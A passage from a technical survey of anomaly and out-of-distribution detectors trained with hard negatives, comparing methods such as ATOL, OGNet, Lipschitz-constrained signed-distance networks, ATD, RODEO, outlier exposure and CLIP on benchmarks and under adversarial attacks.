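On CIFAR-10, letting the two sets of noise values overlap raised ATOL's miss rate to 88%. Removing the distance requirement raised it to 41%, and removing feature matching raised it to 22%. With a randomly weighted generator that had never learned to produce realistic images, the miss rate was only 20.8%. This was lower than with any of the competing generators, which suggests that clean labels matter more here than realistic negatives.

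ATOL does not carry over directly to one-class detection. With only one class, its feature-matching term does not depend on the features, so it no longer aligns the artificial data with the real data.

### Fluctuation between training steps

Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Adversarially Learned One-Class Novelty Detection Using Pseudo Anomalies*, measured the instability of the earlier adversarial detector in which a network restores noisy images and a discriminator learns to reject the restorations. On MNIST, the detector's AUROC averaged only 0.805 over about 500 training steps, although it was much higher at some of them. On the footage of pedestrians, it changed substantially even between consecutive epochs.

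The discriminator in that design learns to spot flaws in restored normal images rather than anomalies, so Zaheer and colleagues stop the adversarial training early and give the discriminator a different task.

They save two states of the restoring network, an old one that restores images badly and a newer one that restores them well. Both then stay fixed while the discriminator trains alone. It learns to accept real images and the new network's restorations, and to reject two kinds of negative:

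- **Old restorations**, which the old network makes from normal images.
- **Pseudo-anomalies**, which the old network makes by averaging the codes of two normal images and decoding the result. The new network then restores this image.

The pseudo-anomalies influence training far more than the old restorations, because they have a weight of 0.999 in the loss and the old restorations only 0.001. Some pseudo-anomalies may be mislabelled, since the average of two similar 3s may decode to another acceptable 3.

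The adversarial stage of training ends when the old network's reconstruction error on normal images is more than 1.25 times the new network's. If the old error is 0.10, for example, the new error has to fall below 0.08.

In the same MNIST experiment, the revised detector averaged 0.977 over the training steps. On the pedestrian footage, it raised the AUROC from the original design's 0.929 to 0.983. The method's first version, OGNet (2020), used the old network and had no automatic stopping rule. It averaged 0.964 over ten runs on MNIST. Adding the rule raised this to 0.971, and the full revision reached 0.979. So most of the improvement in stability came from retraining the discriminator, and the stopping rule added a little.

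### Choosing settings without anomalies

Choosing when to stop is part of a wider problem. Every method here has settings, such as the number of rounds, the weight on the negatives or the size of the codes, and a one-class learner has no anomalies to compare them on. Most researchers, however, used some of the anomalies in their benchmarks to choose settings.

| Study | How anomalies could affect the settings |
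|---|---|
| Vernekar and colleagues | They tuned on one OOD dataset for each in-distribution dataset, and that dataset was also in the test. |
| Ermaliuc and colleagues | They fixed the number of rounds at 250, but monitored the AUROC during training. |
| Oberdiek and colleagues | They compared settings using all the OOD datasets in the test. |
| Zheng and colleagues | They chose settings by OOD detection on validation datasets. |
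| Zaheer and colleagues | They compared ways of making pseudo-anomalies on the MNIST test set, then used the best one throughout. |

The stopping rule of Zaheer and colleagues needs only normal images when it runs. But they also plotted the AUROC for different values of its threshold, which requires labelled anomalies, so those anomalies may have influenced their choice of 1.25.

Reporting the saved version with the best test score is more misleading when training is unstable. Suppose a detector's AUROC varies independently between saved versions, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher who tests 20 versions and reports the best can expect about 0.89, while an engineer who has no anomalies to test on has to pick a version at random and can expect 0.80.

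The engineer can choose settings without anomalies, as Dionelis and colleagues did for OMASGAN. One option is to score each version on fresh negatives from a fixed distribution, using the weighted error from the level-set theorem. In the pump example, uniform negatives between −12 and 12 would reveal the gap in the one-sided classifier, which accepts 56% of them, while the two-sided one accepts 14%. With many features, uniform negatives are too easy to reveal such gaps. The engineer would need validation negatives close to the data, and some of those could again be mislabelled normal examples.

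## Limits on the classifier's slope and attacks on the detector

So far, "adversarial" has referred to training, where a generator or a search produces negatives that the classifier wrongly accepts. The word also describes attacks on a finished detector. An attacker can make the detector accept a photograph of an unfamiliar object by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, or alter a photograph of a familiar object so that the detector rejects it. Training on hard negatives does not make a detector safe from either attack.

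### How small changes add up

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). To hide an OOD image, the attacker repeats three steps:

1. Compute how the anomaly score would change if each colour value changed.
2. Move every colour value a small step in the direction that lowers the score.
3. If a value is now further from the original than a set limit, move it back to the limit.

To cause a false alarm, the attacker raises the score of an in-distribution image. For small photographs, the usual limit on the change to each colour value is 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1.

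These small changes add up over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose the score changes by only 0.01 when any one value goes from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255 in the right direction then shifts the score by 0.96.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tried this attack on OpenGAN, which uses a GAN's discriminator as its detector, in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022). They used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and attacked both the in-distribution and the OOD images. The AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.266 for the version that works on a network's internal features, and from 0.818 to 0.000 for the version that works on pixels. After the attack on the pixel version, almost every OOD image scored as more normal than almost every in-distribution one.

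OpenGAN's discriminator was trained against an adversarial generator, but this did not protect it from attacks. Training on a generated negative lowers the classifier's output at that point and somewhat around it, but an attacker can start from any OOD input and search nearby for the direction in which the output rises fastest. Hard negatives can also make false alarms easier to cause. They pull the boundary close to the data, so an in-distribution input near the edge needs only a small change to cross it.

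### Why an unlimited slope hides distance

An attacker needs only a small change to the input when the classifier's score changes quickly as the input moves. Ordinary training encourages such steep scores because, once the classifier has separated the examples, training can always lower the loss by making the score steeper. Suppose a healthy pump reading lies at 4, a negative at 4.2 and the boundary at 4.1. If the raw score falls by 10 per unit, the two readings score 1 and −1, and each adds 0.31 to the logistic loss. If it falls by 100 per unit, they score 10 and −10, and each adds only 0.00005.

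The size of the score is then a poor measure of an input's distance from the data. Readings of 5 and 50 might both score −10, while a reading of 4.09 scores 1.

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, measured this growth on five sets of points in a plane. They trained an ordinary network with the logistic loss to separate each set from negatives around it. After 10,000 training steps, the steepest slope they found at a training point ranged from 27 to 1,421 across the sets. At a slope of 1,421, moving an input by 0.001 can shift its score by about 1.4.

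Their remedy is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its output can change as its input moves, to 1. For any two inputs x and y, the network f must satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance between them. The limit comes from the network's structure. Each layer's weight matrix is orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect its input but cannot stretch it. Between these layers, the network sorts small groups of values instead of applying a ReLU, and sorting cannot increase the distance between two inputs either. A chain of such steps therefore has a slope of at most 1.

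### Learning a signed distance

A constant function also has a slope below 1, so the limit needs a loss that pushes the scores apart. Béthune and colleagues label in-distribution examples y = 1 and negatives y = −1, and minimise the average of

λ·max(0, m − y·f(x)) − y·f(x).

The first term penalises any example whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least a margin m. The second keeps rewarding higher scores for the data and lower scores for the negatives. On an ordinary network, the second term would push the scores towards infinity, but the slope limit prevents this here.

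Suppose healthy readings fill the range from 2 to 4, the margin is 0.1, and the negatives cover everything below 1.8 and above 4.2. A negative at 4.2 must score −0.1 or less. The score can rise by at most 0.2 between 4.2 and 4, so a healthy reading of 4 can score at most 0.1, which is exactly what the margin requires. A reading of 3 is one unit further in and can score at most 1.1, while a reading of 10 can score no lower than −5.9. The second term rewards all these extremes, so the trained network should reach them.

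Apart from the constant 0.1, these scores are the signed distance to the nearest edge of the data, positive inside the data region and negative outside it. Béthune and colleagues prove the same result for any number of dimensions. The proof requires that the negatives fill a bounded box except for a gap of width 2m around the data, and that the first term of the loss reach zero. A network that only partly meets these conditions still has a slope of at most 1, but its score may be a poor estimate of distance.

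### Moving the negatives towards the data

Nobody knows where the data region ends, so the required negatives can't be sampled directly. The method starts with uniform noise in a box and uses the current network to move each point towards the data. For images, the box contains every possible image. For tabular data, it is ten standard deviations wide along each feature, and the detector automatically rejects anything outside it.

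The gradient gives the direction and distance of the move. In the example, a negative at 10 scores −5.9 and the target score is −0.1. With a slope of 1, a move of 5.8 would take it to 4.2. The algorithm divides this move into T steps and multiplies each by a random number η between 0 and 1 to spread the negatives out along the way. Each step covers a fraction η/T of the remaining gap. With T = 4, the negative ends at about 6.0 if η = 1 and at about 7.6 if η = 0.5.

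The slope limit also helps keep the negatives from moving into the data. A point whose score is 5.8 below the target is at least 5.8 away from any point that reaches the target, so a move of 5.8 cannot overshoot the target. Béthune and colleagues prove that once the negatives fill the space outside the gap, they stay there in later rounds. A GAN's generator, by contrast, is trained to imitate the data.

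This guarantee requires training the network fully before each new set of negatives. That takes a lot of computation, so Béthune and colleagues take only a few training steps between sets. They warn that this weakens the theory and can make training oscillate. They also assume that real examples are much denser than random noise inside the data region, so that the few negatives that start there do little harm.

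### A certificate for each input

The slope limit gives a guarantee against every attack up to a given size. If an attacker adds a change δ to an input x, the new score f(x + δ) differs from f(x) by at most ‖δ‖. An input whose score lies 0.8 from the threshold therefore keeps its classification under any change of Euclidean length below 0.8. This holds even if the attacker knows every weight in the network, and whatever search method they use.

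A certificate guarantees that the verdict is stable but not that it is correct. If the detector wrongly accepts a faulty reading with a score 0.8 above the threshold, small changes to the reading cannot correct that verdict. The guarantee also depends on the units of measurement, because Euclidean length does. For a pump, the guarantee limits an attacker only if a unit of vibration and a unit of temperature are comparably hard to falsify.

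If the score approximates distance from the normal range, extreme anomalies are the hardest to hide, because the further a reading lies outside that range, the more an attacker has to change it.

Certified AUROC extends the guarantee to a whole test set. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε can lower an in-distribution input's score by up to ε and raise an OOD input's score by up to ε. The certified AUROC is therefore the share of pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input in which the in-distribution score is higher by more than 2ε.

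Suppose two healthy readings score 0.5 and 1.0, and two faulty ones score −0.2 and −1.0. Subtracting each faulty score from each healthy one gives 0.7, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. These are all positive, so the ordinary AUROC is 1. At ε = 0.4, three of the four differences exceed 2ε = 0.8, so the certified AUROC is 0.75. Computing it requires only the scores, not an attack. The paper prints the formula with the 2ε shift in the wrong direction, which would make the certified AUROC rise with ε, but its reported results correctly fall as ε grows.

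### Results with the slope limit

In the image tests, one class was normal and the other nine were anomalies. The table gives the average certified AUROC over the ten classes. The first row, with no attack, is the ordinary AUROC.

| Largest Euclidean change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.574 |
| 8/255 (0.03) | 0.932 | 0.531 |
| 16/255 (0.06) | 0.899 | 0.488 |
| 36/255 (0.14) | 0.784 | 0.384 |
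| 72/255 (0.28) | 0.575 | 0.225 |

On MNIST, the method's ordinary AUROC is no lower than Deep SVDD's 0.948. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD and a one-class support vector machine both reach 0.648, which is 0.074 higher than the method's score. The slope limit may not account for all of this gap, because the methods also differ in their losses, networks and use of negatives. Béthune and colleagues used the same settings for every class and say that tuning the margin for each class would have raised the scores considerably.

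The certified AUROC varies widely between digits, which the averages don't show. At a change of 0.28, it is 0.962 for the digits 0 and 1 but only 0.141 for 2.

These certified changes are small. A change with a Euclidean length of 0.28 can shift one colour value by 72 of its 255 levels, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.3 levels. The usual attack changes every value by up to 8 levels, which can reach a length of 1.74, about six times the largest change in the table.

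*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) tested the method of Béthune and colleagues against this larger attack. The method's AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.608 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.229 on CIFAR-10. CSI, an unprotected detector, fell from 0.938 to 0.000 on MNIST and from 0.943 to 0.027 on CIFAR-10. The slope limit therefore gives some protection beyond the certified range, but this is of little use on CIFAR-10, where the detector was weak even before the attack.

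Béthune and colleagues also tested 19 tables. Their method's average rank was 7.1 among 15 methods, close to the one-class support vector machine at 7.5 and well ahead of Deep SVDD at 11.2. Isolation forest ranked best at 4.5. The results varied widely between tables. Their method reached 0.947 on a set of spoken vowels, where isolation forest reached 0.739, but it averaged only 0.675 on a table of web traffic, where isolation forest was almost perfect.

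The training tables included unlabelled anomalies, so this was not strictly one-class learning. Béthune and colleagues also reported results for the best of four margins on each table, and choosing that margin requires labels. They gave no certified AUROC for tables, so the comparison does not show how much protection the method provides on them.

The method does worst on images whose pixel distances poorly reflect differences in content. With photographs of cats as the normal class and dogs as the anomalies, its AUROC barely exceeded 0.55. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to Euclidean distance and suggest trying distances better suited to images. The method's robustness certificate would then cover changes measured by the new distance.

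### Training the detector on attacked images

Adversarial training, a more common defence, trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. It can protect against larger changes than current certificates cover, but it gives no guarantee. Tests measure the detector's performance only against the attacks tried.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that a detector needs to be trained on both attacked in-distribution images and attacked OOD images. A detector trained only on attacked in-distribution images learns nothing about OOD images that an attacker has disguised. Their Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD) trains on three kinds of example.

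It begins with a network that has already gone through adversarial training as a classifier of the in-distribution images. With its last layer removed, this network turns each image into a list of features that change relatively little under attack. A generator G then produces artificial features from random noise, because imitating features is easier than imitating whole images. The discriminator D learns to accept features from in-distribution images and reject the rest. It maximises

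E_in[log min D(φ(x*))] + α·E_out[log(1 − max D(φ(x*)))] + (1 − α)·E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where φ produces the features, z is random noise, and α is 0.5. The minimum and maximum are over all images x* whose colour values differ from those of the original by at most 8/255. The first term uses in-distribution images that an attacker has made look as unfamiliar as possible. The second uses real outliers, photographs of food from a dataset called Food-101, that an attacker has made look as familiar as possible. The third uses the generator's features without attacking them.

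ATD is not a one-class method, because it trains on real outliers and takes its features from a classifier that needs class labels. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also used photographs of house numbers as OOD examples to choose which version of the discriminator to keep.

The ATD paper gives two reasons for not attacking the generated features. The generator already trains to fool the discriminator, so the paper treats its output as adversarial. The generated examples also keep changing during training, and attacking them can make training, which is already unstable, even less stable. In a version of ATD that generated images instead of features, attacking the images slightly lowered the AUROC under attack, from 0.560 to 0.546.

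The first reason is weaker than the second. A generated example can fool the discriminator without being the most deceptive point in its neighbourhood, and OpenGAN's collapse shows that training against a generator provides little protection by itself.

### ATD's results

The main test averaged the AUROC over eight OOD datasets, none of them used in training. The attack was PGD with a limit of 8/255, run for 100 steps against ATD and 10 steps against OpenGAN.

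| Method and in-distribution data | No attack | In-distribution images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD, CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| OpenGAN on features, CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ATD, CIFAR-100 | 0.877 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.553 |
| OpenGAN on features, CIFAR-100 | 0.958 | 0.198 | 0.324 | 0.088 |

ATD is somewhat less accurate on unaltered images but much more accurate under attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider it more realistic to attack only one image in a pair, since changing both doubles the attacker's budget. AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and keeps the most damaging result, lowered the last column only slightly further, to 0.688 for CIFAR-10 and 0.545 for CIFAR-100.

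The robust features matter most. On CIFAR-10, with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked, the AUROC was 0.029 with features from an ordinary network, 0.511 with robust features but ordinary training of the discriminator, and 0.693 with the full method. All three versions used the generator and real outliers, so these results do not show how much the generated negatives contribute.

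The average also includes some easy OOD datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, ATD reached 0.902 on MNIST digits when both in-distribution and OOD inputs were attacked. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those of CIFAR-10, it reached only 0.380.

ATD also depends on which real outliers it is trained with. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced small photographs of objects with house numbers, digits or random noise, ATD became notably worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. The generator evidently did not make up for the poorer outliers.

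### Negatives close to the data

A calculation based on a theorem by Mirzaei and colleagues shows why training on distant outliers gives poor protection. Suppose healthy pump readings have mean 0, faulty ones have mean 3, both have variance 1, and an attacker can shift any reading by 0.5. If the training negatives also have mean 3, the boundary lies at 1.5. Under attack, the false-alarm and miss rates are both 16%. If the negatives have mean 6, the boundary moves to 3. The false-alarm rate under attack falls to 0.6%, but the miss rate rises to 69%.

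RODEO makes nearby negatives with a diffusion model. It needs a text label for the normal class. Given "screw", for example, it finds related words such as "nail" and descriptions of defects such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a real image, and the diffusion model removes the noise step by step. At each step, CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, guides the image towards one of the new words or descriptions. A filter discards results that still match the original label too well. A classifier then trains on attacked versions of the real and generated images.

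RODEO attacks its generated negatives, which is possible because they are finished images, not the output of a generator still in training. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal, its AUROC was 0.874 without an attack and 0.702 under PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. It was 0.693 under AutoAttack and 0.705 under a newer version, Adaptive AutoAttack. Mirzaei and colleagues also tried an attack without access to the network's gradients. The AUROC fell much further on MVTec's photographs of manufactured objects, from 0.615 to 0.149, even though the attack was limited to 2/255.

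They also kept the adversarial training and changed only the source of the negatives:

| Source of negatives | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.644 | 0.152 | 0.601 | 0.116 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.873 | 0.693 | 0.900 | 0.428 |
| RODEO | 0.874 | 0.702 | 0.994 | 0.946 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs worked about as well as RODEO's generated negatives. On MNIST, where photographs look nothing like the data, RODEO's negatives more than doubled the AUROC under attack. So generated negatives can improve resistance to attack, but RODEO uses them together with adversarial training. Generating them also requires a text label and models trained on large collections of other images.

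### Harder tests

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tested ATD and RODEO on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 alone. Their own method, AROS, uses class labels but no real outliers. It fits a normal distribution to each class's features and draws artificial negatives from the low-density parts. The features then pass through a layer that acts like a physical system with stable resting points, so a slightly disturbed input should settle where the original would.

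| Method | No attack | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.362 | 0.348 |
| RODEO | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.359 | 0.323 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.764 |

ATD and RODEO both fall below chance on this pair, though each scored about 0.69 under attack when the OOD datasets included easier ones. Most of AROS's advantage seems to come from the stable layer. Replacing the loss that enforces stability with an ordinary classification loss lowered the AUROC under PGD from 0.801 to 0.176, while leaving out the artificial negatives from low-density regions lowered it only to 0.765.

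Later work tests a wider range of attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for several, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. *HALO* (2025) tests attacks on in-distribution images, OOD images and both. It also checks whether attacked images that fool HALO also fool ATD, and vice versa, and tries Square Attack, which uses no gradients. These checks help to detect a defence that only hides its gradients, which makes PGD fail while other attacks still succeed.

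An attack designed around the defence is an even harder test. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) evaluates a detector that shifts images at random, which makes its gradients unreliable. To counter this, the adaptive attack averages the gradient over ten random shifts before each step. Under this attack, the AUROC was 0.671 on MVTec and 0.625 and 0.554 on two similar datasets. Most of the detector's scores were 5 to 10 points lower than under ordinary PGD.

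Detectors that measure distance between a network's internal features can fail completely when an attacker targets them. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), such a detector caught every altered CIFAR-10 image when the attacker did not try to evade it. When the attacker also minimised the feature distance, the detector caught none, and neither did a second detector fitted to different data. Feature distance guarantees nothing about image distance unless the network that computes the features also has a limited slope. Even a slope limit would not have certified these images, because the attacker changed them by a Euclidean distance of about 12, far more than the changes that Béthune and colleagues considered.

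## How the method compares with other detectors

Generating hard negatives takes extra computation and tuning, so it is worthwhile only if it catches more anomalies than less demanding methods do. The most direct evidence comes from tests that change only the negatives. In these tests, DROCC's search raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by about 0.05 over random negatives, and PLUME's learned changes helped only alongside a contrastive term. Comparisons with other kinds of detector are less direct because the methods also differ in their networks and training data.

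### The CIFAR-10 ranking

*Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) examined the top 24 methods, as of April 2024, in a public ranking for CIFAR-10 with one class treated as normal. The top nine all used networks pretrained on other images, and two of them also trained on real images of other objects. Fourteen of the 24 methods had learned from other classes in one of these ways or from labelled anomalies.

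| Rank | Method | AUROC | What it used besides normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.996 | Pretrained network, real outliers |
| 2 | Fake It Till You Make It | 0.991 | Pretrained network, generated negatives |
| 5 | CLIP, no further training | 0.985 | Pretrained network |
| 9 | PANDA | 0.962 | Pretrained network |
| 10 | CSI | 0.943 | Nothing |
| 23 | GEOM | 0.860 | Nothing |

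Hayashi and colleagues argue that the top nine should not count as one-class methods, because a one-class learner must not use real data from other classes. Their rule allows artificial data, so a detector trained on generated negatives qualifies. A GAN-based method ranked 16th with a score of 0.906, but it was trained on labelled anomalies.

CSI is the best method that meets the rule. It trains a network to give similar features to lightly altered copies of a normal image and different features to strongly altered ones, such as rotated copies. In effect the rotated copies are negatives, but the designer chooses the alteration instead of training a generator to fool the detector. CSI's 0.943 is far above the 0.74 to 0.75 reported for DROCC, PLAD and the ensemble of discriminators on the same benchmark. OMASGAN's 0.85 would rank just above last place.

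CSI and GEOM both benefit from CIFAR-10's upright photographs, so the ranking does not show which method would do better on images of satellites or machine parts that can appear at any angle.

Fake It Till You Make It, which teaches a pretrained network to separate normal images from negatives generated by a diffusion model, came second. CLIP reached 0.985 without negatives, so pretraining may account for most of the second-place score. Hayashi and colleagues doubt that generated negatives are a promising approach without pretrained networks or real outliers, since normal data contain no evidence of what other classes look like. They see more promise in training tasks such as predicting an image's rotation. But this approach also relies on an assumption about anomalies, that whatever helps a network recognise rotation will also help it recognise unfamiliar objects.

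Hayashi and colleagues also object that most studies report AUROC and never choose a threshold, although anyone using a detector must choose one without seeing other classes. For applications, they drop their rule and recommend using data from other classes wherever it helps.

### Real images as negatives

Outlier exposure replaces artificial negatives with real examples that are presumably not normal, such as random photographs from the internet. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) tested it on six image datasets with one class as normal. For CIFAR-10, they drew the outliers from a collection of 80 million small images, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For ImageNet-30, which has 30 classes of larger photographs, they used other ImageNet classes. None of the outliers came from the classes used as anomalies in the test.

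They compared two ways of using the outliers. One was an ordinary two-class classifier. The other, hypersphere classification (HSC), adds negatives to Deep SVDD. HSC's estimate that an input x is normal is

f(x) = e^(−‖φ(x)‖²),

where φ(x) is the network's output. An input that the network maps to a distance of 0.5 from the origin gets 0.78, and one at a distance of 2 gets 0.02. Training minimises the usual classification loss, and without negatives this reduces to Deep SVDD with its centre at the origin. HSC accepts a ball in the network's output space, while the ordinary classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. HSC should therefore depend less on having negatives on every side of the data.

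| Normal data | Deep SVDD | CSI | HSC with outliers | Classifier with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.648 | 0.943 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet-30 | 0.611 | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.590 | – | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.568 | – | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.863 | – | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| MNIST | 0.976 | – | 0.982 | 0.984 |

On photographs, the ordinary classifier beat every earlier method that did not use pretraining, and HSC was nearly as good. The choice of loss hardly mattered once real outliers were available. Outliers helped less with textures and closely related birds, and were almost no help with digits and clothes.

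The original Deep SVDD paper reported a score of 0.948 on MNIST, but Liznerski and colleagues obtained 0.976 when they ran the method themselves. OCGAN's 0.975 and the discriminator ensemble's 0.979 look like clear improvements over the original score but not over the newer one.

### How many outliers are enough

An ordinary classifier needed only about 256 random outlier photographs to beat CSI, the best earlier method on ImageNet-30. Negatives sampled uniformly from the space of possible images would be far less efficient, probably because photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, so a random photograph resembles the test anomalies more than random noise does.

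HSC did better than the ordinary classifier with very few outliers. The classifier overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet-30 and the bird images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, HSC did well with a single outlier, while the classifier needed many.

Liznerski and colleagues then asked how much the choice of a single outlier matters. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find the outliers that gave the best and worst AUROC on the test set.

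| Single outlier | CIFAR-10, HSC | CIFAR-10, classifier | Ten ImageNet classes, HSC | Ten ImageNet classes, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.793 | 0.755 |
| Worst found | 0.433 | 0.316 | 0.392 | 0.263 |

When trained with one well-chosen photograph as an outlier, HSC scored above DROCC's published average on CIFAR-10, though finding that photograph required labelled anomalies. With a badly chosen photograph, both methods scored below chance. The worst outliers often had colours similar to the normal images, which seems to contradict the case for hard negatives near the data. Liznerski and colleagues suggest only that nearby outliers may be less useful when there are few of them. A single nearby negative constrains the boundary in one place, so the result does not rule out a benefit from thousands spread around the data.

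The harder leave-one-class-out test used nine CIFAR-10 classes or 29 ImageNet classes as normal. Both methods needed more outliers to perform well in this test. With all the outliers, scores were slightly lower than with one normal class, and the ordinary classifier was again the best.

Random photographs were of little use as outliers for finding defects in manufactured objects. On MVTec, HSC scored about 0.70 and the classifier 0.66, and adding more outliers barely changed the results. A detector that used a pretrained network scored about 0.99. Photographs of unrelated objects do not help a classifier learn what a scratched screw looks like, and relevant industrial images are hard to obtain. The usefulness of photographs also varied by dataset in RODEO's experiments, where ImageNet photographs matched its generated negatives on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

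Generated negatives are therefore most useful where related real data are scarce. For the pump monitor, recordings from other machines might serve as outliers, but only if they share useful features with the readings of a failing pump.

### A few real anomalies

Sometimes an engineer has a few recordings of actual faults. Raitoharju (2025), in *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification*, studied how many are needed before an ordinary two-class classifier becomes the better choice. The study used 14 tasks from six small datasets, including measurements of irises and wheat seeds, with 35 to 157 normal training examples per task.

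The study compared a one-class support vector machine with a two-class one and with Raitoharju's method, which generates additional negatives. A support vector machine uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. Raitoharju's method changes the kernel so that it depends on how the two examples relate to a set of reference points. The reference points are the real negatives and artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The support vector machine still trains only on normal examples.

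The score is the geometric mean of the share of normal examples accepted and the share of anomalies rejected. A detector that accepts 90% of normal examples but rejects only 40% of anomalies scores 0.60. The table gives the averages over the 14 tasks.

| Real negatives | One-class machine | Two-class machine | New kernel, real negatives only | New kernel, real and generated negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
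| 5 | 0.737 | 0.700 | 0.746 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| 20 | 0.759 | 0.841 | 0.828 | 0.837 |

With 5 real negatives, adding generated ones raised the score by 0.049, but with 20 the gain was only 0.009. The two-class machine was narrowly ahead at 20 and beat all the one-class methods from 30 onwards. These figures are averages, and scores varied widely between tasks. With 5 negatives, the two-class machine separated one species of iris perfectly but scored only 0.216 on a survey of residents' happiness.

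Even the plain one-class machine used the real negatives to choose its settings, so its scores are probably higher than they would be without them. The test anomalies also came from the same classes as the training negatives. Twenty recordings of worn bearings may be enough to detect worn bearings, but these results do not show that they would help detect a leaking seal.

### Pretrained networks

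CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, can detect anomalies without any training on the normal data. Liznerski and colleagues compared each test image with two captions, "a photo of a" followed by the name of the normal class, and "a photo of something". If s₁ and s₂ are the image's similarities to the first and second caption, the anomaly score is

e^(100·s₂) / (e^(100·s₁) + e^(100·s₂)).

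An image with similarities of 0.27 and 0.24 gets a score of 0.05, and one with 0.24 and 0.27 gets 0.95.

| Normal data | CLIP, no further training | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-30 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.902 | 0.946 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.890 | 0.947 |
| MNIST | 0.590 | 0.960 |

Without further training, CLIP beat all the methods in the previous comparison except on MNIST, where it was barely better than chance. Fine-tuning on normal images and outliers raised its MNIST score to 0.960, still slightly below Deep SVDD. Pretraining thus helps most when the new data resemble the pretraining data, and only when the engineer can describe the normal class in words, which is easy for birds but hard for vibration readings.

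These scores may overstate how well CLIP would handle something unfamiliar, because it has probably seen many pictures of the classes that serve as anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern and point out that when CLIP's developers removed images that overlapped with their test datasets, performance fell only slightly on average. But CLIP could still have learned about cats and trucks from other pictures.

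### Clusters in place of class labels

When the normal data contain several classes, a detector can try to recover them. Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, do this in three steps:

1. Divide the unlabelled images into clusters with SCAN, an algorithm that trains a network to put each image in the same cluster as its nearest neighbours while keeping the clusters equal in size.
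2. Treat the clusters as classes, and fine-tune a pretrained network to predict them.
3. Score a new image by its distance, in the network's features, from the nearest normal image.

The network has to distinguish the clusters, so it avoids the trivial solution without any negatives. The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs, as the OOD inputs.

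| Method | Pretrained network | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GOAD (predicts rotations) | None | 0.772 |
| CSI | None | 0.892 |
| Features from SCAN | None | 0.902 |
| Nearest neighbour | ResNet-152 | 0.865 |
| Fine-tuned on clusters | ResNet-152 | 0.933 |
| Fine-tuned on clusters | Vision transformer | 0.967 |

A similar method with the true class labels reached 0.984, so the clusters recovered much of the benefit of labels even though only 88% of images were in the right cluster. Clustering quality still mattered, because fine-tuning with K-means, a much simpler algorithm, raised the nearest-neighbour score only from 0.865 to 0.873.

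The method does not always outperform other detectors. With photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs, CSI reached 0.998, while SCAN's features reached only 0.943. SCAN also assumes classes of roughly equal size, which would not hold for a pump that idles 95% of the time, and it works best on photographs with one central object.

Cohen and colleagues also found that averaging the network's weights over several rounds of fine-tuning is a simple remedy for scores that fluctuate during training. The AUROC after each of five rounds was 0.929, 0.889, 0.929, 0.926 and 0.923, while the averaged network reached 0.933. Averaging requires no anomalies, whereas several of the adversarial methods depend on stopping training at a good moment.

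### Hand-designed anomalies for tables

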